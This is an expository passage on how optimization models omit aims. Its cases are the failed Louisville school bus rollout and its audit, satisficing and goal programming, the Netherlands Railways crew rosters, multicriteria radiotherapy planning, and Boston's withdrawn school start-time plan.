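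The school board then commissioned an audit. Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, published in March 2024, compared what the district had asked for with what AlphaRoute wrote in its notes. The district's stated objective was efficiency that would improve students' experience, with later starts for older students, less crowded buses and shorter rides. AlphaRoute's version began with reducing the number of buses and also mentioned start times. Prismatic Services criticized it for ignoring crowding and ride length. This is only partly fair, because the same notes included both as limits, cutting the number of older students allowed on a bus from 66 to 60 or 55 and capping rides at 70 or 90 minutes. Minimizing the number of buses was also reasonable, because the district could not run more buses than it had drivers. But the number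 of buses is a poor guide to other costs. Miles driven in December rose by 45% between 2022 and 2023, partly because more students were staying at schools outside their new zones.

The time allowances were a worse problem.

| Allowance | District's answer | AlphaRoute's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Time per stop | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
| Extra time per student | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
| Wait at a school before the next run | Probably 5–10 minutes | 5 minutes |
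| Arrival before the opening bell | "15–20?" minutes | 5 minutes |

On a run with ten stops and 40 students, roughly typical for the district, stops and boarding take about 17 minutes by the district's figures and about 8 by AlphaRoute's. Most drivers now made three runs each morning instead of the usual two. If the district was right, a bus would be 25 minutes behind after three runs, unless the timetable had slack elsewhere. The question marks suggest that the district's representative was guessing too. A few people with stopwatches could have settled the matter for a tiny fraction of the $858,167 that the district paid AlphaRoute. Even if every bus had been on time, arriving five minutes before the bell would have left students no time for a school breakfast.

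On the first day, buses were late more often for schools that started later, which is the pattern such delays would produce. Among buses with usable GPS records, 45% arrived after the bell at schools starting at 7:40, compared with 74% at schools starting at 8:40 and 82% at those starting at 9:40. Badly defined zones in the GPS system may have distorted these figures somewhat. Drivers getting lost on early runs would also have made later runs late, so the pattern does not prove that the allowances caused the lateness.

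The district itself had set the limit that the auditors at Prismatic Services considered most harmful. It let buses arrive up to 40 minutes before the opening bell or after dismissal, and in some scenarios up to an hour. Some staff said they had meant this only for exceptional cases, but AlphaRoute's draft timetable applied it generally. The auditors also found stops that required children to cross multilane roads without a crosswalk, which local drivers would probably have rejected on sight.

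### The missing trial

The district had planned to start with a few schools in August 2022, but instead it launched the new routes, start times and school-choice rules everywhere on the same day a year later. The director of transportation asked to join the planning and was refused. Some staff told the auditors that transportation specialists lacked experience or would not be objective. UPS also worried about people attached to old methods, but it chose team members who were open to new ideas and knew which practices to keep.

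People spotted the plan's faults even without a trial. In the auditors' survey, 77% of principals had major concerns when they first saw their routes, and nearly all who had concerns told someone. They entered their objections in a shared spreadsheet but did not believe head office was reviewing the entries systematically. When one school pointed out that its buses would not arrive until more than an hour after dismissal, head office replied, in effect, "let's see what happens on the first day of school." Several days before opening, the district's leaders had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. The district had recorded the reasons for rejecting the plan, but nobody had the job of sorting them or the power to delay the launch.

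Drivers who were used to route sheets of about 12 pages got sheets of more than 30. The sheets left out directions from the depot to the first stop, and drivers had no extra time to practise. Tatia Prieto, the founder of Prismatic Services, led the audit and told state legislators that the schedule had not allowed for testing or feedback (*Findings Regarding JCPS Transportation Efficiency and Effectiveness*, 2024).

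The district might have taken warning from other cities' experience. According to Fortune (2023), Columbus, Ohio, had gone back to its old software midway through a school year because it could not adjust AlphaRoute's routes quickly. Cincinnati said it had needed to reroute and physically check every stop. Boston, which the company also listed as a client, said it had made only limited use of the software.

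### AlphaRoute and the district respond

Within a week of the failure, AlphaRoute said the district had added about 5,000 stops to its plan without adjusting the times, the Louisville television station WHAS11 reported. Superintendent Marty Pollio initially gave a similar explanation and declined to blame the company, according to Louisville Public Media's *Audit reveals JCPS botched transportation rollout*.

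Prismatic Services concluded that staff had added the stops to repair an incomplete plan, saying AlphaRoute had left out most of two schools and some 1,500 students whom the district had allowed to stay at their old schools. John Hanlon, AlphaRoute's chief executive, told Louisville Public Media that the claim about the two schools was "100% untrue" and that fewer than 100 students lacked a morning or afternoon stop. Prismatic's estimates add up to 5,018 stops, almost exactly the number added. The match is less convincing because the largest estimate, 3,000 stops, assumes that each of the 1,500 students needed a separate new stop in both directions, though neighbours often share one. Neither AlphaRoute nor the district could tell Prismatic how many stops the staff had added for each reason.

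The added stops may have been necessary, but they may also have made the timetable unworkable. Staff added many of them by hand and estimated the extra minutes with ordinary map applications, because they had only recently been trained on AlphaRoute's software.

The two sides also disagree about who caused the delay. According to the audit, the district expected the final routes by May but received them on 17 July. Hanlon says that AlphaRoute delivered a complete plan in May and that the district then asked for another, using student data it did not send until mid-June. Emails confirm that the district sent data for a "final scenario" on 13 June and that the resulting plan was ready on 7 July. They support Hanlon on the late data but don't show that the May plan was complete. In Louisville Public Media's *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* (2024),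 Prieto replied that the May files were incomplete and that AlphaRoute had shared them so that staff could check stop locations. Even on AlphaRoute's dates, the district had less than five weeks to test the final plan.

Hanlon accused Prismatic Services of a conflict of interest, because it also advises school districts on routes and start times. Prieto answered that her company sells neither algorithms nor routing software. Hanlon's objection is still some reason to be wary of the auditors' estimates, especially as several board members wanted to hire her company to help with the next year's routes. It matters less for the written time allowances, which anyone can compare.

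The district accepted most of the audit. Louisville Public Media (2024) reported that its staff rejected only one recommendation, to name a manager for each outside contract, saying they already did so. They also denied failing to rework the routes after August. The new chief of operations, Rob Fulk, called Prieto's statement that the district was only 17 drivers short "patently false". These disputes are mostly about how to run the buses afterwards and leave the account of the planning largely intact.

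### How much of the failure lay in the model?

Nobody has measured each cause separately, but evidence from the months after the launch suggests that the plan was too tight to work even with practised drivers. If unfamiliar routes and last-minute changes had been the only causes, the buses should have become punctual as drivers learned their routes and staff corrected the timings. In January 2024 the auditors watched morning arrivals at 12 schools, and at ten of them at least one bus came after the bell. Two thirds of principals said that buses were much worse than the year before. The start times had not changed, and most buses still had three runs to complete each morning. The continuing shortage of drivers probably contributed to the delays.

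The goal of using fewer buses was probably the model's least serious fault. Its time allowances and loose limits on how early or late buses could run probably explain much of the lateness that persisted. Missing stops, late data, hurried additions and unprepared drivers better explain why some children got home after nine at night on the first day. The cancelled trial at a few schools could have exposed both sets of problems a year earlier, while the old routes were still running everywhere else.

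## Writing missing aims as constraints and targets

A field trial can reveal that a plan neglects something people care about, but someone still has to put that aim into the model. UPS did this by adding a penalty for every place a delivery came too early or too late. Often nobody knows how large such a penalty should be. A train conductor may know that a day spent going back and forth on one line is miserable without knowing how much money a more varied day is worth. People may find it easier to agree on a limit, such as a minimum number of different routes, and minimize cost within it.

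A limit can help even when its value is a guess. In the invented shop, where each on-call hour saves 2 in wages but loses 5 in sales, a cap of 30 on-call hours raises the stated cost to 1,940 but cuts the net loss from 300 to 90. A manager who suspects that on-call hours lose sales can set a cap without measuring how much they lose.

### Satisficing

The American social scientist Herbert Simon encountered the problem of missing prices in the 1930s, when he studied Milwaukee's playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran jointly. The two agencies' heads seemed to agree on the aims, but they kept quarrelling over how to divide spending between maintenance and supervising play. Under the textbook economic rule, they should have shifted money between the two until the last dollar spent on each did equal good. As Simon (1978) recalled in *Rational Decision-Making in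 Business Organizations*, his Nobel lecture, they could not do this because nobody could measure what a dollar achieved in either use.

*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) described a way of choosing that needs no such measurement. The decision-maker sets an aspiration level, the lowest acceptable result, for each aim and takes the first option that meets every level. Someone choosing a job can set minimums for salary, climate and prestige without deciding how much extra salary would make up for bad weather. Simon named this satisficing in 1956. People raise their levels when good options are plentiful, and when they find none, they lower the levels or look for options they had not considered.

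Simon answered the objection that a person who would accept $16,000 for a house would still prefer $25,000. He pointed out that offers often come one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The best acceptance price on any day is what the seller can expect to get by waiting. Suppose one offer arrives on each of three days, equally likely to be $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000, and the seller must take the last. Waiting for the third day is worth $16,000 on average, so the seller should refuse $14,000 on the second. That makes waiting on the first day worth about $16,700, so the seller should accept only $18,000 that day. This calculation requires the odds of every future offer. A seller who doesn't know them can start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in.

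Simon pointed out that satisficing fits easily into linear programming. The analyst replaces "maximize profit" with a constraint that profit must exceed a set amount, and accepts any plan that meets all the constraints. In practice, most models keep one quantity to optimize and turn the other aims into constraints. Dantzig's diet model did this by setting minimums for nutrients and maximizing fullness.

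*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) reviews more than sixty years of research and finds that satisficing usually does worse than optimizing when the decision-maker knows all the options, outcomes and odds. It can do better when nobody can foresee all the outcomes, or when there are too many options to compare. An analyst whose objective may lack a term cannot foresee all the outcomes, which is a good reason to add limits to a model that looks complete.

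### Goal programming

A plan may not be able to meet every target at once. Suppose the shop's manager wants to spend at most 1,900 on wages and use at most 30 on-call hours. Cutting wages to 1,900 requires at least 50 on-call hours, so a solver would report that no feasible plan exists. Goal programming finds the plan that comes closest to meeting the targets.

The method grew out of *Optimal Estimation of Executive Compensation by Linear Programming*, by Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Robert Ferguson (1955). They used linear programming to estimate a formula for executives' pay, a job that analysts would normally have given to a statistical method such as least squares. No simple formula matches every salary, so the calculation makes the total of the gaps as small as possible. Put targets in place of salaries, and the same arithmetic will choose a plan:

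minimize the sum, over all aims, of *u* × shortfall + *v* × excess

subject, for each aim, to

result + shortfall − excess = target

Shortfall and excess cannot be negative. The weights *u* and *v* may differ from aim to aim, and the analyst sets a weight to zero if missing the target in that direction does no harm. Both of the shop's targets are maximums, so only the excesses matter:

minimize *a* × (wages above 1,900) + *b* × (on-call hours above 30)

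Between 30 and 50 on-call hours, each additional hour cuts wages by 2 and puts the plan 1 hour further above the on-call target. The best plan has 30 on-call hours if *b* is more than twice *a*, and 50 if it is less. The ratio of *b* to *a* is therefore a price, in wages, for each on-call hour above the target, so a manager who chose targets to avoid setting a price still sets one by choosing the weights.

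Analysts sometimes try to avoid this by measuring every miss as a percentage of its target and weighting all percentages equally. For the shop, 1% of the wage target is 19, and 1% of the on-call target is 0.3 of an hour. Equal weights therefore value an on-call hour at about 63, more than three times its wage. Analysts can also rank the targets and satisfy them in strict order. This gives each target infinite weight relative to those below it, so any miss on a lower target is acceptable if it avoids a tiny miss on a higher one.

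Even with the right weight, the model can produce the wrong plan. If *b* is five times *a*, the model penalizes each on-call hour above the target by exactly the sales that hour loses. It still schedules 30, because going below 30 would miss the wage target by more and earn no credit. The shop loses the same 90 as under the cap.

### The price a limit implies

A fixed limit also implies a price. The shadow price of a constraint is how much the best objective value would improve if the analyst loosened the constraint by one unit. Raising the shop's cap from 30 to 31 would replace a regular hour with an on-call hour and save 2, so the cap's shadow price is 2. A manager who sees this figure and keeps the cap is judging that one more on-call hour would do harm worth at least 2.

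This is a much easier judgement than estimating the harm exactly. If the manager thinks an on-call hour does more than 2 worth of harm, the cap should be tighter, and if they think it does less, the cap should be looser. In the shop, each on-call hour does 5 worth of harm and saves 2, so the right cap is zero. A cap of 30 would be right if the harm grew with use and reached 2 at the thirtieth hour, for instance if the first on-call hour lost a fifteenth of a unit in sales, the second two fifteenths, and so on.

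Solvers report shadow prices for linear programs without extra work, although each price holds only over a limited range. Shadow prices can also prompt people to question requirements they had taken for granted. With the cap in force, the last of the shop's 100 hours of cover costs 20, so the manager might ask whether that hour brings in as much.

In stock control the implied price can be startling. Take a bakery that must decide each morning how many loaves to bake, with no second batch and no use for leftovers. Its service level is the chance that it meets all of the day's demand. Another loaf is worth baking as long as the chance of needing it, times the cost of a lost sale, exceeds the chance of not needing it, times the cost of an unsold loaf. The two sides balance when:

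service level = cost of lost sale ÷ (cost of lost sale + cost of unsold loaf)

Suppose a loaf costs 1 to make and sells for 3, and daily demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. A service level of 95% is optimal only if a lost sale costs 19 times as much as an unsold loaf.

| Service level | Loaves baked | Implied cost of a lost sale |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 109 | 2 |
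| 80% | 117 | 4 |
| 95% | 133 | 19 |
| 99% | 147 | 99 |

A lost sale costs the bakery 2 in profit, which justifies a service level of 67%. A manager who insists on 95% is acting as if each disappointed customer cost another 17 in goodwill. That may be reasonable for a pharmacy selling insulin, but probably not for a bakery. Raising the service level from 95% to 99% multiplies the implied cost of a lost sale by about five.

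The manager may instead have meant that customers should get 95% of the loaves they ask for. The bakery would then need only 107 loaves, and the implied cost of a lost sale would be about 1.7.

### The "Church Circles" rosters

Shadow prices are less useful when a plan consists of many yes-or-no choices, as a railway's crew schedule does. The analyst can instead change a limit, solve the model again and compare the costs. *Reinventing Crew Scheduling at Netherlands Railways* (Abbink, Fischetti and colleagues, 2004) describes how Netherlands Railways (NS), the main Dutch passenger operator, did this hundreds of times to settle a bitter dispute. Four of the five authors worked for NS, the developer of its scheduling software or a consultancy on the project, so they had an interest in presenting the project as a success.

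NS employed more than 3,000 drivers and 3,500 conductors at 29 depots, and they ran about 5,000 trains each working day. Since 2000 its planners had used a program called TURNI to construct duties, each of which is one person's work for one day.

When a driver steps off a late train to take over another, the second train may leave late too. To stop delays spreading this way, NS drew up rules that kept crews on fewer routes and, in principle, let them change trains only during their meal break. People called the result "Church Circles", a mocking Dutch phrase for going round the same spot.

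NS had involved the unions, but when crews learned the details in early 2001 they went on strike for several days. Their main complaint was monotony. Conductors also worried about aggressive passengers, because the new rules left all the work on certain lines in the west to a few depots. Aggressive passengers were most common on those lines. Some employees suspected that management was preparing to privatize unprofitable lines.

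In *Crew Scheduling for Netherlands Railways* (2001), two of the analysts, Kroon and Fischetti, had called variety a key issue in whether crews would accept the new duties. But the crews had not agreed to how much variety they would get.

In April 2001 the two sides agreed that Church Circles would start in June as planned, while the Works Council, which represents employees, designed an alternative. If management rejected the alternative, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. The council's consultants first held discussions with 700 people from all the depots. They then picked 300 employees at random and brought them together in four groups of 75 for several two-day conferences.

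Meanwhile, analysts turned the employees' suggestions into rules for TURNI and took the results back to the next conference. They measured cost by the number of duties, the risk of delay by how often crews changed trains, and variety by the number of routes and train types at each depot. An employee who asked for more variety could see how many extra duties it would require.

Hundreds of runs narrowed the suggestions to five main alternatives. In May 2002 the Works Council chose one called Sharing-Sweet-and-Sour. Management accepted it after long negotiations over the exact levels, during which the analysts used TURNI to show the effect of each setting. TURNI had also produced the Church Circles duties, so the remedy was to change the rules and who had a say in them.

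### Sharing the sweet and the sour

"Sweet" work meant varied routes and Intercity trains, and "sour" work meant old trains and lines with aggressive passengers. The rules set a minimum number of routes for each depot, capped the share of its work on lines with aggression, and limited how much the shares could vary between depots. Under Church Circles, the depot in The Hague had done all the work on one such line, through Zoetermeer. Under the new rules, crews from Eindhoven, Heerlen and Venlo did some of it, although The Hague still did most. The rules spread the aggression among depots without reducing it, and some depots could end up with less sweet work than before.

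To limit monotony, the analysts defined a score for each duty:

repetition in duty = number of routes in the duty ÷ number of different routes in the duty

If a driver makes 12 trips in a day, the score is 1 when every trip is on a different route, 3 when the trips cover only four routes, and 12 when the driver shuttles along a single route. The average score over all duties had to be below 2.7, and the average at each depot below 3.0.

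A limit on an average looks awkward for a linear model, because nobody knows in advance how many duties a depot will have. The solution is to calculate the score of each possible duty before choosing among them. The depot's limit then becomes a simple sum:

total of (score − 3.0) over the depot's chosen duties ≤ 0

A duty that scores 2 lowers the total by 1, and one that scores 5 raises it by 2. Within this and the other limits, TURNI searches for a set of duties that covers every trip and minimizes an objective function. The function mainly counts duties, but it also includes penalties for such things as an unfair division of sweet and sour work, so NS used both limits and penalties. For the drivers' 14,678 trips on a typical Tuesday, TURNI took almost 15 hours to find its best solution, which had 965 duties.

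### Savings and punctuality

The new rules took effect in December 2002 with the 2003 timetable. The 2004 timetable involved 3.2% more work, but planners covered it with only 1.2% more duties, a saving of about 2%, or more than $7 million a year. Management gave up part of this saving to make the schedules more acceptable to crews, which left an estimated 1.2%, or $4.8 million. Both timetables ran under the new rules, so the comparison shows that planners became more efficient at working within them, not that Sharing-Sweet-and-Sour was cheaper than Church Circles.

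After the change, the share of trains arriving no more than three minutes late rose gradually from about 80% to about 85%. Abbink and colleagues attribute some of this to better motivated crews, but also mention more reliable trains and more intensive track maintenance. Whatever the cause, the rise makes it doubtful that good punctuality required monotonous work. However, traffic controllers found the more complicated duties harder to rebuild after a serious disruption.

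The software also helped NS find constraints that were too tight. For 2005, NS hoped to save another 2.5% by relaxing some of them. Its analysts had found, for example, that cutting the time allowed for changing trains from 25 to 20 minutes would barely affect punctuality. The savings figures imply a crew budget of about $400 million, so the overly tight constraints were costing NS roughly $10 million a year.

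### Complaints return

In December 2016 the VVMC union called a strike at Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Hoofddorp, again over monotony. According to DutchNews' *Train strike planned for Friday due to ‘monotonous’ work* (2016), crews objected to working conditions issued that September, which restricted them to a set number of daily journeys from one location. NS called the announcement premature and invited the union to talks.

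The complaint does not prove that NS had broken its limits on repetition, because a depot's average can be within the limit even when a few of its duties are very repetitive. If nine duties score 2 and a tenth scores 11, for example, the average is 2.9, which is within the limit. The tenth duty is tolerable if everyone takes a turn at it, but not if the same people always get it.

The original rules did not settle who would get it. Breugem (2020) explains in *Crew Planning at Netherlands Railways* that NS divided duties among depots centrally, and each depot then arranged them into rosters by hand. Employees in a roster group rotate through the same weeks, so they share the work evenly, but one group may get worse duties than another. Breugem also points out that a fair roster can be unpleasant, because two groups may have equal workloads over a year and still have some exhausting weeks.

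NS has since considered applying the rules to each employee over a set period. In *Railway crew planning with fairness over time*, Van Rossum, Dollevoet and Huisman (2024) tested a method that plans successive stretches of time and uses penalties to correct accumulated unfairness. On real NS data, with up to 572 conductors, it met the individual rules for an average of 95.2% of employees. In a group of 572, that rate would leave about 27 people with less than their fair share of good work or more than their fair share of bad, which a depot's average would not reveal.

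*The Fair Periodic Assignment Problem* (2025) considers a stricter standard, under which all workers rotate through exactly the same tasks. It gives methods for finding the smallest workforce that can do this. Comparing that number with the workforce needed without the fairness rule shows how many extra workers the rule requires.

### When every limit is met

The limits of 2.7 and 3.0 were negotiated, and different negotiators might have settled on 2.5. Where repetitive duties are cheaper, a model that minimizes cost will use as many as the limit allows. Crews then get about the least variety their representatives accepted, even if a little more would cost almost nothing. Simon expected people to raise aspirations that proved easy to meet, but a limit in a model stays the same until someone changes it.

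*Template and constraint-based models for the optimization of schedules* (2024), by Van den Hurk, van den Broek and colleagues, describes a more recent NS experiment in building rosters from time slots that planners would fill with duties later. The first model had no objective. It only had to satisfy rules on such things as rest periods and free weekends, and it found rosters for all three depots tested. Although these rosters met every rule, an NS roster expert judged them unattractive, partly because the workload was uneven. In one group of part-timers in Utrecht, some weeks had five working days and another had two.

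The researchers then added a penalty for weeks with more working days than the contract average. The part-timers' weeks now had three or four working days each, and the expert found the new rosters more satisfactory. But for the Utrecht depot, with 218 employees, the calculation took almost 40 hours instead of just over an hour and a half. NS experts still wanted days off to fall together and shifts to start progressively later within a run of working days. Both would require further constraints or penalties.

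## Weighing several aims and showing the choices

Netherlands Railways and its crews reached agreement by comparing schedules that balanced cost and variety differently. It is often easier to choose among actual plans than to set a weight or limit in advance, and analysts have systematic ways to produce plans worth comparing.

### Why weights can miss a good plan

The usual way to combine aims is a weighted sum, which multiplies each measure by a number for its importance and adds up the results. Suppose a school district wants to spend as little as possible on buses and also to avoid moving children's start times by more than an hour. Its weighted sum could be:

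score = bus cost + *p* × number of children moved

The weight *p* is what the district would pay to spare one child the move, and the best plan has the lowest score. The district has three plans to choose from (the figures are invented):

| Plan | Bus cost | Children moved | Score if *p* is $500 | Score if *p* is $1,000 | Score if *p* is $1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | $10 million | 8,000 | $14 million | $18 million | $22 million |
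| Middle | $14 million | 5,000 | $16.5 million | $19 million | $21.5 million |
| Gentle | $18 million | 0 | $18 million | $18 million | $18 million |

No plan in the table beats another on both cost and children moved, so all three lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of plans that cannot be improved on one aim without worsening another. A school board might well find the cheap plan too harsh and the gentle plan too expensive, and want the middle one. But the middle plan never scores best, because the cheap plan beats it whenever *p* is below about $1,333 and the gentle plan beats it whenever *p* is above $800. An analyst who raises *p* step by step will see the number of children moved drop from 8,000 to zero at $1,000, and may conclude that no plan exists in between.

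No choice of weights selects the middle plan, because an even mixture of the cheap plan and the gentle plan would also cost $14 million and would move only 4,000 children. That mixture is impossible, since a school can't open at two different times, but a weighted sum never selects a plan that does worse than a mixture of other plans, even an impossible one. In a linear program mixtures are possible, so fewer plans are out of reach of the weights. The weights still tend to pick extremes, such as the shop's roster made up entirely of on-call hours.

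A more reliable method is to optimize one aim and set limits on the others. If the district minimizes bus cost and allows at most 6,000 children to move, it gets the middle plan. Repeating the calculation with limits from 8,000 down to zero finds all three plans. But this can take a lot of computing. With four aims to limit and ten levels for each, the analyst has to solve the model 10,000 times.

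### Plans that differ as much as possible

A frontier shows trade-offs only among the aims in the model. Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, argued that public planning always involves other aims. The plan people would like best may therefore lie off the frontier, because it can be much better on an unmeasured aim while being a little worse on every measured one. Brill and his colleagues proposed using the model to find plans that score almost as well as the best one but differ greatly from it, so that people can judge them by whatever they care about.

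The analyst first solves the model in the usual way and decides how much of the best score to give up, say 5%. The original objective then becomes a constraint, and a new objective pushes the plan away from the choices made so far:

minimize the sum of all variables that were above zero in earlier plans

subject to cost ≤ 1.05 × lowest cost, and all the original constraints

Each new plan adds its variables to the sum, and the analyst repeats the step until it produces no new plans. Brill, Chang and Hopkins called this method "Hop, Skip and Jump" and demonstrated it on a land-use problem.

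In the shop, the cheapest roster on paper has 100 on-call hours and costs 1,800. Minimizing on-call hours while capping the cost at 1,890 gives 45 regular hours and 55 on-call hours. If the manager accepts a cost up to 12% above the minimum, the method gives a roster of only regular hours, at a stated cost of 2,000. This roster is the best one when lost sales are included, although the model contains no information about sales. A manager who saw it beside the original might remember that staff called in at short notice sell less.

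The tolerance matters because at 5% the manager would never have seen the best roster. The plans may also differ in ways nobody cares about. For example, two sets of bus routes can share almost no variables because they assign the same streets to different buses. An analyst has to define the variables so that a large difference in the model is also a large difference to the people choosing.

### Moving along the frontier in radiotherapy

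A radiotherapy plan sets the intensity of many small beams so that a tumour gets enough radiation and the surrounding organs get as little as possible. In conventional planning, a planner chooses weights and dose limits, computes a plan, looks at the result and tries again until a doctor accepts it. The weights have no medical meaning, so the planner has difficulty knowing which one to change or by how much.

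The alternative is to compute a set of plans along the frontier beforehand. The doctor then moves a slider for each organ, and the software blends the plans and displays the doses. Blending works because the dose at any point in the body is the sum of what the beams deliver there, so averaging the beam intensities of two plans also averages their doses. A clinic can therefore use a mixture of plans, which a school district can't do.

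Craft, Hong and colleagues (2012) tried this at Massachusetts General Hospital and reported the results in *Improved Planning Time and Plan Quality Through Multicriteria Optimization*. They planned treatment for ten patients with brain or pancreatic tumours, once in the conventional way and once by moving along a frontier. Average planning time fell from 135 minutes to 12, although the doctor's share rose from 4.8 minutes to 8.6. Three weeks later, the treating doctors compared each pair of plans without knowing which was which, and preferred the new plan for all ten patients. The hospital had treated the patients with the conventional plans, so the study could not show whether the new ones would have improved their health. Craft had helped to develop the method he was testing.

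Later studies support the saving in time more clearly than the gain in quality. In *Multicriteria Optimization Enables Less Experienced Planners to Efficiently Produce High Quality Treatment Plans*, Kierkels, Visser and colleagues (2015) had novices use the method to plan treatment for 20 patients with head and neck cancer. The novices took about 43 minutes per plan, compared with about 205 for conventional planning. Two specialists rated both sets of plans without knowing their origin and scored them about equally, which is a good result for novices but well short of being preferred in every comparison.

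It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from letting doctors choose. In *Toward Fully Automated Multicriterial Plan Generation* (2013), Voet, Dirkx and colleagues had a computer produce plans from a fixed, ranked list of aims, similar to the ranked targets in goal programming. Doctors chose the computer's plan over a hand-tuned one in 32 of 33 comparisons, although nobody had moved along a frontier to make it. *Multicriteria Plan Optimization in the Hands of Physicians* (Müller, Shih and colleagues, 2017) compared plans that doctors made by moving along a frontier with plans that specialist planners made the same way. The quality was similar, though the two groups set different priorities. Replacing manual adjustment of weights with a more thorough search may explain much of the improvement Craft and his colleagues found.

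### Boston's bus routes

Unlike a doctor choosing a plan for one patient, a school district has to choose one timetable for thousands of families who want different things. Many of those families will find out about the trade-off only when they see their own child's new start time.

Boston Public Schools was spending more than a tenth of its budget on transport when it held a competition in 2017 for a better way to plan its bus routes. The winners were Dimitris Bertsimas, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his doctoral students Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin. Their method, described in *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019), computes several sets of routes for each school, each balancing the number of buses against students' travel time differently. Shorter routes may need more buses at one school, but each bus is free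 sooner to serve another. A second calculation then picks one set for each school to minimize the number of buses across the district. Choosing the best routes for each school separately would have repeated the mistake of McKean's delivery department, which looked only at its own costs. In tests on invented districts, computing two sets for each school instead of one cut the number of buses by 20%.

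Boston staff had planned the existing routes by hand, using 650 buses, and the new method needed 530. To make the change easier, the district removed only 50 buses in the first year, which saved about $5 million without lengthening the average ride of about 23 minutes. Unloading might take only three minutes, but the researchers required buses to arrive 10 or 15 minutes before the bell so that a delay on one run would be less likely to spread to the next. Louisville's plan, six years later, allowed five minutes. John Hanlon, Boston's chief of operations during the project, was by then running AlphaRoute, the company that designed the Louisville routes.

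### A joint model of buses and start times

Boston's school start times dated from 1990. Schools opened at about 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30, so that one bus could serve up to three schools each morning. Schools were supposed to rotate among the three times every five years, but the district never enforced this. By 2017, 74% of high school students started before 8:00, which research links to lost sleep and poor health. A third of elementary students finished after 4:00, and in winter some went home in the dark. Parents most wanted start times between 8:00 and 9:00, and schools in whiter, better-off areas were more likely to have them, according to David Scharfenberg's 2018 Boston Globe article, *Computers Can Solve Your Problem. You May Not Like The Answer*.

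The cost of a timetable depends on the bus routes, and the routes depend on the timetable. Even with three possible times for each of 125 schools, the number of timetables has 60 digits, so nobody could compute routes for each one. As a proxy for cost, the researchers estimated how easily a bus could finish a trip to one school and begin a trip to another, for every pair of schools and every pair of start times. A pair of trips scored −1 if the bus could start the second at once, and the score rose to zero as the gap between them approached a set maximum.

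Because this proxy accounted for only two schools at a time, it favoured timetables with too few early and late starts, which needed more buses. So the researchers added a term that spread the start times across the morning. They also computed full routes for invented districts to check that timetables with good scores needed few buses.

The complete objective was a weighted sum:

minimize the sum, over all aims, of weight × (costs for single schools + costs for pairs of schools)

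A cost for a single school might be a penalty for opening a high school before 8:00. Costs for pairs could account for bus sharing, or penalize two large high schools for sending students to the same station at once. Together, the two kinds of cost could also measure inequality, because the squared difference between two groups' average costs breaks down into terms for single schools and pairs. The computer changed the times of a few schools while holding the others fixed, kept any improvement, and repeated the process from many random starting points. A run took about half an hour.

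### What Boston asked families

The district had asked parents and staff to rate start times from 7:00 to 9:30 on a scale of 1 to 7. The researchers rescaled each person's answers so that the favourite time scored 1 and the least favourite 0, and gave parents twice the weight of staff. Times between 8:00 and 8:30 were the most popular, but people disagreed within every school. The researchers then plotted the average score against the number of buses, which showed the district a trade-off in its start times for the first time.

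Satisfying people's preferences turned out to be expensive. Bertsimas and his colleagues write that each extra point of satisfaction could cost dozens of buses and tens of millions of dollars. The dollar figure looks too high, since taking 50 buses off the road saved only $5 million a year, but even a few million dollars for one point would be hard to justify. The district set the preference score aside, except for schools with many special education students, and turned to aims that had come up in its public consultation:

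- more high school students starting after 8:00
- fewer elementary students finishing after 4:00
- better times for schools with many special education students
- savings on transport that could go to classrooms

It also wanted to achieve all of these fairly.

The consultation was narrower than it seemed. In its presentation *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), the district said it had engaged about 20,000 people, but more than 10,000 of these were website views. It had met about 400 people in person and heard from 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff through the survey. Schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates. In a statement on the Boston Teachers Union website, parents and students complained that nobody had asked parents whether they would accept earlier elementary school starts in return for later high school starts.

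### The new timetable and the protests

The School Committee unanimously approved the aims on 6 December 2017. The next day, the district published the timetable, which was to take effect the following autumn.

| | Existing timetable | Proposed timetable |
|---|---|---|
| High school students starting before 8:00 | 74% | 6% |
| Elementary students finishing after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |
| White students starting between 8:00 and 9:00 | 39% | about 54% |

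Ellen Goodman, a law professor, gives the figures on race in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). About 54% of students in each of the other main racial groups would also have started between 8:00 and 9:00. Under the existing timetable, white students were the only group for whom that slot was the most common. Bertsimas and his colleagues put the annual saving at up to $18 million, while *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, a later paper on the project, gives $12 million.

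To achieve this, the district would have changed the start times of 105 of its 125 schools, with a median change of one hour. *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), a Boston.com article, reported that 17 elementary schools would have moved by two hours or more. Some would have started at 7:15 instead of 9:30, with classes ending in the early afternoon. Parents with children at different schools faced as many as three bus schedules.

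Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition against the plan, and about 200 opponents went to a School Committee meeting, some with signs reading "Families over algorithms". Five city councillors asked the district to reconsider. One of them, Michelle Wu, said that no school's start time should have to move by more than an hour from one year to the next. On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the timetable. In a letter printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he wrote that it had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended." The district kept the new bus routes.

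### Disruption and the objective

The model could have accounted for disruption. In their technical appendix, Bertsimas and his colleagues list limiting changes to current start times among the possible aims they explored with the district. The modeller adds a penalty whenever a school's new time differs from its old one, and can choose how the penalty depends on the size of the change.

The district evidently decided against making low disruption one of its main aims. In the first part of her article for The Regulatory Review, Goodman writes that officials told the School Committee they had chosen their goals over others, including "minimizing overall change in the system." Bertsimas and his colleagues don't mention disruption among the aims behind the final timetable and report no weight for it. The objective may have included a small penalty for disruption, but 84% of schools changed their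 start times, so the penalty can't have had much influence. The survey score would have captured some of the disruption indirectly, since a parent used to a 9:30 start could give 7:15 a low rating, but the district had largely dropped that score too.

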